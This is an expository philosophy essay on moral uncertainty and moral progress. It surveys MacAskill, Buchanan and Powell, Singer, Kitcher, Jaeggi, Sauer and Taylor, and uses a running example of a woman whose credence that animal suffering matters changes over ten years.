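# Moral progress under moral uncertainty: whether it can be made and what would count as progress

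## What are moral uncertainty and moral progress?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or good that would remain if a person knew all the relevant non-moral facts. Moral progress, in its widest sense, is any morally desirable change in a person's outlook or in a society. Both topics are relevant when people change their minds about a moral question without ever having been sure of the answer. They would like to think that their new view is better than the old one, but it is not obvious what justifies them in thinking so.

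Both subjects have a long history, but philosophers neglected them for much of the twentieth century. Seventeenth-century Catholic theologians debated what a person may do when an act might be wrong. The Jansenists ruled out any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while some Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the question came back only towards the end of the twentieth century. Moral progress fell further out of favour. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) recounts that, for much of that century, people saw their loss of belief in moral progress as a sign of moral progress. The philosophers Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum reopened the subject in the 1980s and 1990s.

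### Uncertainty about morality itself

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat out at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she does not know whether she must give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

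In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. One will relieve the complaint without quite curing it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Her uncertainty is empirical, because she knows what she wants for the patient and a label on the bottle would settle the matter. Alice's uncertainty is different, because no further fact about malaria would settle it.

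Real decisions usually involve both empirical and moral uncertainty. Someone wondering whether to buy eggs from caged hens may be unsure what a hen feels, which is largely an empirical question. They may also be unsure how much a hen's suffering counts, which is a moral question that would remain even if they had complete information about hens.

A *moral theory* is a view that ranks or scores a person's options by the strength of the moral reasons for them. It can be as broad as utilitarianism, the view that people ought to bring about the greatest total well-being, or as narrow as the claim that killing is no worse than letting die. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Alice might have a credence of 0.4 that she owes the money to the children and 0.6 that she does not. MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that anyone has such precise credences, and they think their arguments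 would work just as well with rougher ones.

The *choiceworthiness* of an option is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory. Some theories only rank options. Others also fix the size of the gaps between them, so one can claim that giving the £20 beats the restaurant by three times as much as the restaurant beats burning the note. A person can have low credence in a theory that assigns large differences in choiceworthiness. For example, Alice may think a demanding theory of charity rather unlikely and still recognise that, if it is correct, what she does with her evening matters a great deal.

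MacAskill and colleagues give three reasons why a thoughtful person should be morally uncertain. First, ethics is hard, because a moral view depends on many arguments and intuitions at once, and a mistake about just one of them can overturn it. Second, equally intelligent and well-read people disagree on many moral questions, and some of them may have had experiences or heard arguments that would change one's mind. Third, people are overconfident. In studies that compare subjects' confidence with their accuracy, those who claimed 98% certainty were wrong about 30% of the time.

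The last argument extrapolates to ethics from those studies, which used questions with checkable answers. People are overconfident almost everywhere that anyone can check, so they are probably overconfident in ethics too. For ethics itself, the book can suggest only an indirect test, which treats a change of mind as a stand-in for being proved wrong. If someone is 99% confident in utilitarianism and supports egalitarianism a year later, it seems she was too confident. But the test works only if she changed her mind in response to something relevant to the question. If she switched merely because she had made different friends, the switch is poor evidence that her first view was mistaken.

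Moral uncertainty does not justify doubting every moral claim. The same authors think it reasonable to be highly confident that, other things being equal, killing an innocent adult is wrong. They largely set aside which credences a person ought to have in competing theories, because their subject is how to act on the credences one has. But how those credences change is a large part of the question of moral progress.

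### What kind of change is moral progress?

On the account Musschenga and Meynen (2017) give in *Moral Progress*, a change is progress only if the later state is better overall than the earlier one and the earlier state leads to the later through some causal connection. They point out that a patient does not make progress towards health just because he regains weight. An architect who alters a plan at random and happens on a better house has not made progress in designing it. Progress can include backward steps, and it does not require a final destination, since an athlete can keep improving even if there is no perfect performance to reach.

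A claim of moral progress therefore has two parts, which Buchanan and Powell call descriptive and normative in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). The descriptive part is that a certain change took place, and the normative part is that the change was a moral improvement. Historians can often establish the descriptive part, but they cannot establish the normative part by the same means.

Philosophers disagree about which changes count as moral progress. On the *broad* conception in the survey by Sauer and colleagues, any morally desirable change counts. On a *narrow* conception, the change must also come from using or improving people's moral capacities, such as reasoning about right and wrong or caring about strangers. If a tyrant dies of cancer and his subjects are better off, that is moral progress only on the broad conception, because nobody's moral capacities played a part. *Vindicating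 Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, draws a similar distinction based on moral attitudes rather than capacities. It gives falling child mortality as an example of the broad kind, since no change in moral attitudes obviously brought it about.

Some possible cases of moral progress come from people who acted without moral motives. In 212 CE the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free adult men in Rome's territories. Some historians surmise that he wanted taxes, soldiers and quiet provinces. Buchanan and Powell deny that a lucky natural event, such as a tyrant getting cancer, could be moral progress, but they allow a weaker sense of the term that could include morally unmotivated human actions like Caracalla's.

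A trend can also begin as one kind of progress and become another. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. If the sociologist Norbert Elias and the psychologist Steven Pinker are right, the early decline came mainly from stronger states and growing markets, which gave people selfish reasons not to harm one another, so it was progress only in the broad sense. Buchanan and Powell argue that many people have since internalized the prohibition on killing and extended it to strangers, and this change does involve their moral capacities.

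Musschenga and Meynen divide morality into beliefs, motives and emotions, conduct, and the institutions of a group, and moral progress could be an improvement in any of these. One can add concepts, which shape what people are able to believe. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, the people who suffered it found it harder to understand the wrong and to explain it to others.

Musschenga and Meynen assume that these components depend on one another, so that progress will show up in all of them. That seems too hopeful for individuals, who often come to believe they should do something and then do not do it. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier 2022) distinguishes moral progress from "mere ethical progress", an advance in moral theory alone. Buchanan and Powell suspect that better concepts and reasoning are first gains in knowledge, and become moral progress only when they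 improve people's virtues, motives or compliance with sound norms.

Accounts of moral progress also differ on whether it applies to individuals or societies. Singer, like Buchanan and Powell, holds that a society progresses when enough of its members do. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin, whom Sauer and colleagues cite for the opposite view, applies the term only to societies, practices and periods of history, not to individuals. Progress is harder still to judge for the whole world. A country may abolish a cruel punishment while it grows more callous towards refugees, and there may be no common measure for weighing the gain against the loss. Most of the confident claims in this literature are that a particular practice improved in a particular place.

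### The difficulty of the missing standard

Suppose a woman called Ruth has a credence of 10% that animal suffering matters greatly when she is thirty, and 60% when she is forty. In those ten years she changes her mind about how much animal suffering counts, but her knowledge of the facts hardly changes. At thirty she already knew how farmers keep laying hens, and she never doubted that hens feel pain.

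She has moved towards the correct view if animal suffering does matter greatly, and away from it if it does not. So if someone had described the next ten years to her at thirty, she would have given the change in her view a 10% chance of being an improvement. At forty, she gives the same change a 60% chance.

Anyone who is morally uncertain faces this problem, because calling a change an improvement requires a standard of better and worse, and they are unsure of the standard too. Musschenga and Meynen call such a standard an "evaluative base" and do not insist on a particular source for it. To persuade the Dutch that their institutions have improved over a century, one can use the moral tradition that the Dutch now share. This is good advice for addressing people who already agree on the base, but it is of little use to Ruth, who is unsure what belongs in it. The index of progress that the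 philosopher Dale Jamieson proposes, which includes respect for animals alongside the abolition of war and slavery, has the same limitation. Ruth has plainly improved by that index, but a person who gives the importance of animals a credence of 10% has no reason to accept that item.

Judging the past by one's present views is misleading because it can make even random changes look like progress. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whither Moral Progress?*, illustrates this with a random walk, a path in which chance decides each step. Suppose coin tosses had moved Ruth's credence up and down for ten years, and it had stopped at 60%. If she measures progress by closeness to what she thinks today, the path ends in perfect agreement with her, as it would have if it had stopped at 5%. Yudkowsky concedes that the problem remains even if people don't consider their own morality the best possible. He is unsure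 of the moral status of chimpanzees and can easily imagine a later civilisation that counts them as people and condemns his own, but being able to imagine wiser successors does not show that past changes went in the right direction.

A common way around the problem is to start with changes that nearly everyone accepts as progress, such as the abolition of slavery, and ask what they have in common. Buchanan and Powell do this. According to Sauer and colleagues, critics object that the method takes today's moral outlook for granted. Buchanan and Powell list better treatment of some animals among their apparent instances of progress, but in the case of Ruth at thirty, that item is the one in dispute.

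Buchanan and Powell answer the worry about the present by making their whole account provisional. Earlier generations were often wrong about morality, and Buchanan and Powell see no reason to believe that the sources of those errors have gone away. Any list of sound norms or kinds of progress must therefore stay open to revision. They argue that this holds whether moral truths exist independently of anyone's thinking or depend on some ideal procedure of reasoning, because people have imperfect access to either. This is a sensible attitude, but it does not by itself give Ruth a way to tell a good revision from a bad one. She can, however, judge the end of slavery with great confidence while remaining unsure about hens, and her confident judgments may help her with the uncertain ones.

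### Learning or drift

Ruth might learn more by asking what changed her mind. MacAskill and colleagues use the term *moral information* for anything that should change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim, including arguments, experiences and intuitions. If moral information moved Ruth from 10% to 60%, and the shift was about as large as the information warranted, she learned something. *Drift* is a change of moral view whose causes have no bearing on whether the new view is better.

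She could have either kind of history. In one, she notices that she would be appalled to see a dog kept the way farmers keep pigs, and she looks for a difference that could justify treating the two animals differently but finds none. In the other, she takes a job with a company that sells meat substitutes, and her opinions shift to suit her financial interests. MacAskill and colleagues warn of biases from vested interests, peers, culture and upbringing.

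Most real cases are harder to classify. Suppose that Ruth became a vegetarian after her friends did. She may simply have conformed, but disagreement with thoughtful people is a reason to reconsider, so their example may also have been evidence. Her earlier credence may have been biased too, since she enjoyed meat at thirty and that enjoyment may have kept her credence at 10%. Losing her taste for meat would not be an argument against eating it, but it could make her more open to such an argument.

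Learning also differs from improvement. Ruth might respond sensibly to misleading considerations and end up further from the correct view, or she might reach the correct view by luck, like the architect with the random plan. The definition of moral information also contains a "should", so applying it requires a standard of good moral reasoning. The difficulty then lies in choosing that standard, but the definition may still help, because people who disagree about animals can often agree that a salary is not a reason.

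Ruth's case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. What would make her change count as progress? Can she, or anyone, learn better moral views and tell that they have done so? How should she act in the meantime? Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. For example, she might know exactly what would count as an improvement but have no way to find out whether it had occurred.

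She has to choose what to eat while still uncertain. MacAskill and colleagues describe an easy version of her problem, in which a diner would enjoy the foie gras and the vegetarian risotto equally. If she has any credence that animal welfare matters, and sees no moral reason on the other side, she should order the risotto, whether that credence is 10% or 60%. The size of her credence begins to matter when the risotto is worse or costs more. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalists, deny that her uncertainty about basic moral principles affects what she ought to do, even in those cases.

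## Which outcomes would make a moral change an improvement?

Ruth could judge the change in her view of animals by its results if she knew which results to look for. *Is There Progress in Morality?* (Jamieson, 2002) describes a "Naïve Conception", on which moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. To apply this definition, Ruth has to decide what makes a state of affairs better and which acts are right.

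A change can meet this definition even if the later state is still bad, as the Blog of the APA points out. Applying the definition also does not require ranking every possible state of affairs. Jamieson notes that a person who knows that A is better than B can call a move from B to A progress without knowing how C compares with either. This helps people who are morally uncertain, because they are often sure of some comparisons but not others.

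Some philosophers judge a change by how people arrived at it. The more familiar standards concern its content or results.

### Welfare and respect

Utilitarians measure progress by total well-being, so they can count improvements with very different causes. Sauer and colleagues give the examples of the declining acceptability of cruel punishments, which involved people's moral ideas, and rising material prosperity, which they attribute largely to markets.

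A higher total is not always an obvious improvement, however. Suppose a hundred people stay as happy as they were, and one more, slightly happy person comes into existence. The total rises although nobody is better off than before. Jamieson denies that this would be enough for moral progress, since we cannot "breed our way" to it. A utilitarian could use average well-being instead, but then the newcomer makes the world worse merely by being less happy than her neighbours, which seems just as odd.

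Judging moral change by other single values leads to stranger conclusions. Jamieson remarks that if equality were the only criterion, we might think morality has declined since people lived as hunter-gatherers. He also notes that Nietzsche sometimes seems to want the misery of the many to grow so that a few can create great art. On that view, spreading misery could be a sign of progress.

A Kantian might judge moral progress by people's motives. Sauer and colleagues describe a criterion on which a society progresses as a larger share of its members' actions come from respect for other people as ends in themselves, not only as means. Motives are hard to measure. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may be acting from honesty or from fear of losing customers, and she may not know which herself.

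Life can also get much better without a rise in the share of respectful actions. Sauer (2019) argues in *Butchering Benevolence* that markets let millions of strangers cooperate to make something as simple as a pen without needing to care about one another. If merchants ended a famine because shipping grain had become profitable, the Kantian measure might not change. A Kantian could say that people's circumstances had improved but their morality had not. That is reasonable on the narrow conception of progress, but it leaves out much of what most people hope for from a better world.

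### The widening circle

Peter Singer judges moral progress by the growth of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take to count morally. In his account, moral concern once stopped at the family or tribe, then extended to nations and eventually to all of humanity, as in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He wants the circle to include most animals and future generations too. The criterion is attractive because it brings abolition, votes for women and animal protection under one description.

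The idea of an expanding circle is also rather crude. In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, Ruiz (2026) separates the circle's width (which beings have any moral standing) from its depth (how much weight their interests get). Singer gives equal weight to comparable interests, whoever has them. Many other people think that animals and foreigners count, but for less. Both groups may include the same beings in the circle and still treat them very differently. Ruiz observes that men rarely treated women as having no moral standing. Much of the progress women made was therefore a gain in weight within the circle.

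Widening the moral circle can also be a mistake. Buchanan and Powell give the example of fetishism, attributing human or superhuman powers to lifeless objects. If a village lets its children go hungry in order to make offerings to a statue, it would do better to take the statue out of the circle. They concede that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one, so a cautious person might still lean towards inclusion. But they also think a strong enough commitment to everyone could weaken people's commitments to their own communities too much.

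The historical trend is also less clear than the metaphor of an expanding circle suggests. Gwern's essay *The Narrowing Circle* raises the possibility that people have shifted their moral concern from some groups to others over time. Ruiz mentions that ancestors and sacred objects may have lost consideration. Whether that loss was a moral improvement depends on whether they had interests, and we can't determine that from how wide the circle is.

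Some moral progress has little to do with who belongs to the moral community. Sauer gives the example of life insurance, which people once found morally repugnant. When they stopped condemning it, they removed an act from the list of wrongs without admitting any new being to the community or necessarily giving anyone's interests more weight. Sauer says the same of early vaccination and of showing a flushing toilet on screen.

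Sauer's more important examples, homosexuality and interracial marriage, are harder to classify. One could say that people began to give more weight to the interests of gay people, which would deepen the circle. Sauer replies that greater inclusiveness did little to end this discrimination, and that fading disgust was more important. He offers little direct evidence about the causes, so life insurance is the safer counterexample. He also admits that he is largely looking for different means to the gains people associate with a wider circle, such as less discrimination and less cruelty to outsiders.

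A defender of the expanding circle could stretch the metaphor to cover life insurance, but Ruiz thinks this would make it useless. If every improvement counts as an expansion by definition, then "expanding the circle" is just another name for moral progress and cannot explain what the improvements have in common.

### Several standards at once

Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, which are real freedoms to do or be something in an important area of life, and holds that governments should secure at least a minimum of each. They include life, bodily health, practical reason, play, affiliation with other people and control over one's environment. Sauer and colleagues prefer a standard like this one, with several dimensions, because they fear that a single criterion will lead people to overlook whatever it leaves out.

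Buchanan and Powell also defend a plural view, but they list ten kinds of change that count as moral progress, whereas Nussbaum lists things a person needs.

| Type of progress | Example |
|---|---|
| Better compliance with sound norms | People refrain from killing strangers because they think it wrong, and not only from fear of punishment |
| Better moral concepts | People tie blame to what someone knew and chose, and not merely to what they caused |
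| Better understanding of the virtues | Honour comes to mean integrity instead of readiness to avenge an insult |
| Better moral motivation | People feel sympathy for those who suffer outside their own family or group |
| Better moral reasoning | Doctors learn to consider a patient's autonomy as well as their health |
| Proper demoralization | People stop condemning interracial marriage and lending at interest |
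| Proper moralization | People start condemning duelling, footbinding and rape within marriage |
| Better understanding of moral standing | Abolitionists recognise that Africans have equal basic moral status |
| Better understanding of morality itself | People expect reasons for a moral rule and no longer accept a bare command |
| Better understanding of justice | People accept that they owe justice to later generations |

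Widening the circle of moral concern belongs mainly under moral standing, though Buchanan and Powell also count some cases as better reasoning, because people noticed that they were applying a rule inconsistently. They argue that the variety of improvements on their list counts against simpler theories. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, for example, holds that moral progress consists mainly or entirely in understanding moral concepts more deeply, as when people realise that equality applies between men and women. Buchanan and Powell agree that this is one kind of progress but doubt that all the others fit that description.

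The types in this table depend on the words "proper", "better" and "sound". A society that came to accept torture would also have dropped a moral ban. Someone who still believed that interracial marriage was wrong could accept all ten types and classify the acceptance of such marriages as improper demoralization. The typology therefore helps to sort improvements that one already recognises and to notice kinds that a simpler theory would miss, but using it to identify an improvement requires some prior view about which norms are sound.

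### Human prosperity and factory farming

Over the last two centuries, human life has become much longer and richer in most of the world. Over the same period, farmers began to raise huge numbers of animals in close confinement to produce cheap meat, eggs and milk. Whether these changes together were an improvement depends on the criterion.

If only human welfare matters, it was clearly progress. If animal welfare matters as well, the answer depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. Imagine a country of 10 million people in which each person gains 10 units of well-being a year as the country grows rich, while the number of farm animals rises from 10 million to 100 million. The people gain 100 million units a year. If each of the 90 million extra animals has a life that is half a unit a year worse than nothing, their suffering subtracts 45 million and the total still rises. At 2 units,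 it subtracts 180 million and the total falls. The total starts to fall once the figure passes about 1.1 units. Whether the true figure is higher or lower than that depends partly on what the animals feel and partly on how much their suffering counts, and Ruth changed her mind about how much it counts.

The circle criterion could support either verdict on how our treatment of animals has changed. Sauer and colleagues note that two hundred years ago people ridiculed the idea of treating animals humanely. Far more people now grant animals some moral standing, yet many of them accept a great deal of animal suffering in exchange for slightly cheaper eggs. In Ruiz's terms, the circle has grown in width but has very little depth at its edge. If we judge by what happens to animals rather than by what people believe about them, things may well have become worse.

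Respect for persons does not clearly settle whether the change was an improvement. Kantians base moral status on the capacity for practical reason, which would exclude hens. The people who made the country rich may have acted from respect or from self-interest. Two of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list, life and bodily health, have improved, but the list also includes people's relationship with other species, and factory farming is hard to count as an improvement there. Since she does not reduce the capabilities to a single measure, a gain in health need not make up for that failure.

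A person who cannot reach an overall verdict can still use Jamieson's point about partial rankings. Suppose A is a rich country with no factory farms, B is a poor country with none, and C is a rich country with many. She may be confident that A is better than B. If people could give up the farms without losing much, she may also be confident that A is better than C, as long as she gives animals any moral weight. She can then say that C should become more like A, even if she doesn't know whether C is better than B. For most practical purposes, this judgment is more useful than a ranking of B and C, because nobody has to choose between the whole modern economy and the world of 1800.

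### Starting from agreed cases

Buchanan and Powell start with the changes that nearly everyone accepts as progress and sort them into types, rather than first choosing among the rival criteria. They then use the types to test theories of progress. It counts against a theory if it cannot accommodate one of the types.

Critics including Buddeberg and Sterelny think this method takes present opinion for granted and, according to Sauer and colleagues, may even reinforce Eurocentric and neo-colonial ideas. A reviewer of Buchanan and Powell's book in The New York Review of Books makes a similar complaint about all theories that link evolution with moral progress. The reviewer argues that, whatever span of history their theories cover, theorists always defend the values of their own time, place and section of society.

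The worry is serious. If a group of European bishops had used the method in 1300, they might have included the suppression of heresy and moneylending among their agreed cases of progress. They would then have built a theory of progress to fit those cases, and the fit would have seemed to support the theory.

One reply is that the cases are only a starting point. Buchanan and Powell allow that some may not belong on the list. They suggest that in an unjust society that gives poor single mothers little support, it might have been better overall to keep the old norm against unmarried women having children, which many people now regard as an unjustified ban. Theories built on agreed cases can also conflict with present opinion. If abolition was progress because slaveholders had ignored people's interests on the basis of an irrelevant trait, we have to ask whether species is also an irrelevant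 trait. Most people who approve of abolition have not accepted that it is.

Agreement is also more trustworthy in some conditions than in others. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's story of a letter by an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution. She writes to her daughter as a caring grandmother, then remarks with approval that the authorities have broken a tax protester on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. The victims came from the village next to her family's estate, but extreme inequality seems to have made her unable to see them as suffering people. If everyone in her circle agreed with her, their agreement would be weak evidence that she was right. The modern agreement that slavery is wrong is much stronger evidence, because it includes the descendants of enslaved people and survives open criticism.

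This defence works well for abolition and less well for disputed cases. Everyone in a free and equal discussion might share the same blind spot, and hens cannot take part in the discussion. The philosopher Federico Bina maintains that a theory of moral progress needs normative ethics, the part of philosophy that asks what is right and good. That seems right, at least for Ruth's question. She still needs an argument about animals, though cases people agree on can help her test it.

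### Why not fix the criteria now?

Buchanan and Powell think any fixed list of criteria is a mistake. If we defined progress as better compliance with the norms people now consider valid, and one of those norms were wrong, we would have to count stricter obedience to it as progress and its abandonment as decline. By that definition, the bishops of 1300 would have counted the acceptance of moneylending as moral decline. We also could not count improvements in areas that nobody has yet thought of as moral.

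Calling the list provisional would not, according to Buchanan and Powell, save the theories they have in mind, because those theories also assume that the content of sound norms stays the same across different institutions, or that all moral progress is really of one type. Their argument therefore depends only partly on fallibility. A utilitarian could use total welfare as her criterion while being 60% confident in it. The history of moral error does not rule that out, although she would still need some way to take account of the other 40%. To reject the criterion itself, Buchanan and Powell rely on their claim that it cannot explain some types of progress. They add that no one has yet derived the whole of morality from utility or from Kant's principle. That is a good reason to doubt the utilitarian criterion, but it does not refute it.

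Buchanan and Powell also expect the meaning of progress to become more demanding, which is why they call their conception "dynamic". Britain ended slavery in its empire by what they describe as bloodless means, whereas the United States ended it through a war that killed around 700,000 combatants. If people found more ways to improve society without such harm, they might eventually refuse to call an improvement progress if it involved such harm.

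Defining progress instead as movement towards an ideal society faces a dilemma, which Buchanan and Powell take from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal is close to our own society, we can judge it fairly reliably, but it probably shares our society's faults. If it is very different, for example a world of universal love in which nobody works for personal gain, we know too little to say whether people could live well there or even get there by decent means. Gaus therefore favours small improvements. Buchanan and Powell mostly agree, but warn that small reforms can leave the worst injustices untouched. To reduce that risk, they want disadvantaged people to have a real voice and society to tolerate bold experiments in how to live.

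Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, likewise thinks that progress does not require knowledge of a final goal. He compares moral norms to headlights, which light only a short stretch of road at a time but are enough for the whole trip. This is encouraging only if the norms point in the right direction, and we may be unable to tell when they don't if our standard is always open to revision.

Buchanan and Powell anticipate this complaint, which they describe as the charge that their humility comes "at the price of vacuity". If a government reintroduced slavery and said that it had revised its understanding of morality, they could still firmly reject the claim. To accept it, they would have to give up many connected beliefs about equality, cruelty and rights, and the government would have given them no good reason to do so. Someone can be willing in principle to revise a judgment and still be very confident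 in it today.

Ruth gets much less help from Buchanan and Powell's account. A person who doubts that animals matter much could remove the better treatment of animals from the list and keep almost everything else, so the standard is weak on the question where she most wants help. Buchanan and Powell would tell her to look at the conditions in which she formed her view, including whether she had the relevant facts and had listened to people who disagreed with her.

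## Can a change count as progress because of how it was reached?

Ruth is unsure of the truth about animals, so she cannot check her new view against it. But she may know a good deal about how she came to change her mind. *Proceduralism* is the view that a change is progress because of the process that produced it, not because of its content. If proceduralism is correct, Ruth might be able to call her change progress without first settling how much hens matter.

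In *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, Lane (2023) distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of proceduralism, adapting a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls. A criminal trial is an *imperfect* procedure. The right verdict depends on whether the defendant committed the crime, and a good trial makes that verdict likely without guaranteeing it. A *perfect* procedure would guarantee it. A fair lottery is a *pure* procedure, because nobody has a claim to the prize before the draw, and the winner has one afterwards only because the draw was fair. Similarly, a pure proceduralist holds that a moral change is progress only because the right kind of procedure produced it.

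Lane sees several attractions in the pure version. People could act on it, because they know more about how to hold a fair discussion than about the ultimate goals of morality. It could also explain why some reform movements succeeded and others failed. It would not require moral facts beyond human practice, which appeals to philosophers who want ethics to fit with natural science.

Some philosophers have a political reason for judging progress by how a change was reached. Hegel divided world history into four stages of freedom, from the "Oriental despotism" of China, India and Persia to the Prussia of his own day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, critics argue that such rankings gave Europeans a rationale for conquest as a "civilizing mission". Samir Amin objects that Enlightenment thought credited Europe with all of history's major innovations and treated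 colonialism as a means of spreading capitalist democracy. Aníbal Quijano adds that Europe relied on others to become modern, using the unpaid labour of American Indians, black people and mestizos, and their techniques in mining and farming.

This critique is a problem for any standard of progress with fixed content, because the people who hold it can use it to rank everyone else. A procedural standard seems safer because it does not specify which customs a society should adopt, and because colonial governments plainly violated it when they made decisions without involving the people they governed.

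### Kitcher's democratic contractualism

In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher sets out a detailed procedure for finding and solving moral problems, which he calls "democratic contractualism". He thinks early humans invented morality because they had too little sympathy for one another to live together without trouble. He sees later improvements as "progress from" particular problems, not "progress to" a final goal. Kellogg's (2022) review, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the procedure's eleven principles.

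Suppose a woman in 1870 wants to study medicine and no university will admit her. The main steps would go as follows.

1. She complains. A situation is problematic at first sight if some person or group resents the fact that accepted morality permits it.
2. Others consider whether her complaint is urgent. It is urgent if well-informed representatives of every perspective in the group, starting from sympathy with her, would choose it as one of the matters that most need attention.
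3. A conversation begins that includes the perspectives of everyone with a stake, such as women, male students, professors and patients. Nobody may rely on claims that conflict with the best available information, for example that study ruins women's health. The participants must also be "mutually engaged", which means that they treat one another as equals and sympathise with one another's needs.
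4. The participants decide whether the exclusion really is a problem and, if so, what to do about it. A proposal is justified if they would endorse the move from the old arrangement to the new one.
5. The change is progressive if it would survive an indefinite series of further conversations of this kind.

Kitcher adds two rules for people who do not complain or whose complaints nobody takes seriously. Societies should periodically review their restrictions on who may lead which kind of life, even if nobody has objected. If a professor replies that the woman's complaint deserves no sympathy because study does not suit women, his claim needs its own inquiry.

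Nobody can assemble all the stakeholders for every moral problem, so Kitcher suggests that a person thinking alone should try to follow the course the group's conversation would take. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Julia Hermann reports that Kitcher wants conversations about climate change to represent future generations too and considers France's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start.

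Kitcher draws this method from three historical changes: the abolition of slavery, the growth of opportunities for women and the acceptance of love between people of the same sex. He studies moral reform much as philosophers of science often study successful science to work out standards of evidence. In all three cases, people with a serious complaint had to overcome exclusion from the discussion, false beliefs about them and a lack of sympathy. The ideal conversation removes each of these obstacles. Kitcher thinks the changes were needlessly slow and unsteady, although Hermann notes that the acceptance of same-sex relationships came faster than the others.

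A commentator in Kitcher's book replies that much of this history was about power, not conversation. Kellogg points out that nobody invited the suffragists to converse. When St. Louis officials refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter in 1872, she appealed to the Supreme Court, and its nine male justices ruled against her. American women won the vote in 1920, after decades of pressure and after their work during the First World War had undercut the claim that they were too fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Kitcher's views with those of the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who doubts that better arguments often cure the moral blindness of powerful people. She puts more trust in social movements and, in some cases, even violent resistance.

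Kitcher can accept this history because his definition concerns what an ideal conversation would endorse and retain, so votes for women can count as progress however women won them. But this makes his account less procedural than it first appeared. If the hypothetical conversation would endorse Ruth's new view, her adopting it is progress even if she changed her mind for a salary.

Animals raise a different problem. Hens cannot resent that accepted morality permits cages, so a human has to complain for them. If hens count as stakeholders, someone must also represent their perspective, and it is hard to imagine that representative endorsing the cages. If they do not count, people's interest in cheap eggs may easily outweigh the objection to cages. Deciding who belongs among the affected therefore nearly settles a dispute about animals, and Lane remarks that this is a tricky question for Kitcher.

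### Jaeggi's learning process

Rahel Jaeggi, a critical theorist who also commented on Kitcher's lectures, gives the actual process a larger role. In *Progress and Regression* (2025) she describes progress as a way of responding to crises. A society makes progress when it solves its problems through what she calls "a self-enriching experiential learning process", which leaves it better able to examine its own practices. Regression blocks such learning. She thinks we can understand progress only through regression, so she would have us look for signs that a society has lost its capacity to learn.

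Suppose a government faces bread riots. If officials find out why people are hungry and change how they distribute grain, they will probably understand the next shortage better. If they shoot the rioters and close the newspapers that reported the hunger, they lose the means of finding out what is wrong. On Jaeggi's account, the shootings and censorship are regressive even if there are no more riots for years.

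Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, objects that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. At the Wannsee Conference in 1942, Nazi officials used what they had learned from experience to plan the murder of millions of Jews. Jaeggi could reply that the Nazi state was a clear case of regression, since it had destroyed the institutions through which Germans might have criticised it. But if the officials of a more open society had planned a massacre after careful study and debate, we would still deny that they had made progress, mainly because of the massacre itself.

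Sauer cites the banning of thalidomide to show that progress doesn't require learning. This is a weak example, because governments acted after doctors had learned that the drug caused birth defects. His example of a person who gives up crystal meth is stronger. Her life is better without the drug, whether she learned from experience or someone confined her until she stopped. A defender of Jaeggi could agree that the person's life improved but deny, in line with the narrow conception, that this was moral progress. The disagreement is then partly about which improvements count as moral progress.

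Sauer suspects that Jaeggi avoids judgments about content because she fears repeating the colonial ranking of peoples. He argues that a procedural standard would not prevent such a ranking. If progress is learning, societies that have learned less have progressed less, and a conqueror could use that ranking as well as any other. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company, defended empire on procedural grounds, for example, when he argued in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" until free and equal discussion could improve them.

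Sauer accepts that some societies are morally worse than others in some respects, but denies that this gives anyone the right to invade them. He compares the judgment to saying that a second grader reads less well than an adult, which is true and doesn't disrespect the child. The comparison is unfortunate, since colonial officials often described their subjects as children, but his argument does not depend on it. He also points out that if Westerners may not criticise other societies, members of those societies may not criticise the West, which would rule out the colonial critique itself.

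His reply does not address Quijano's complaint, which is about historical fact. Anyone who claims that Europeans reached better norms by learning has to show that they did learn, and that they did not simply grow rich enough from other people's labour to treat one another better.

### Comparing two views

Charles Taylor judges the step from one view to another without requiring the people who took it to have followed any particular procedure. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), he argues that people despair of moral argument because they expect it to supply criteria that both sides must accept and that prove one side right. Such criteria are rare, but it may be enough to show that moving from view A to view B is a gain and that moving back would be a loss.

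He takes this idea from Alasdair MacIntyre, whose 1977 essay *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* starts with ordinary shocks, such as that of a man who believes his employers value him highly until they suddenly fire him. MacIntyre uses the example of Hamlet to explain that a person in such a crisis needs not just the opposite belief but a new story that explains why he held his old beliefs and how they misled him.

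The same pattern occurs in science. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it, so they could not explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. They searched for a hidden mover and never found one. Galileo's successors held that a body in motion keeps moving unless something stops it. This explained both the cannonball's flight and why the search had failed, since there was no mover to find. The Aristotelians had no comparable account of where Galileo went wrong. Taylor concludes that the move to Galileo's view was a gain in understanding and that a move back would be a loss.

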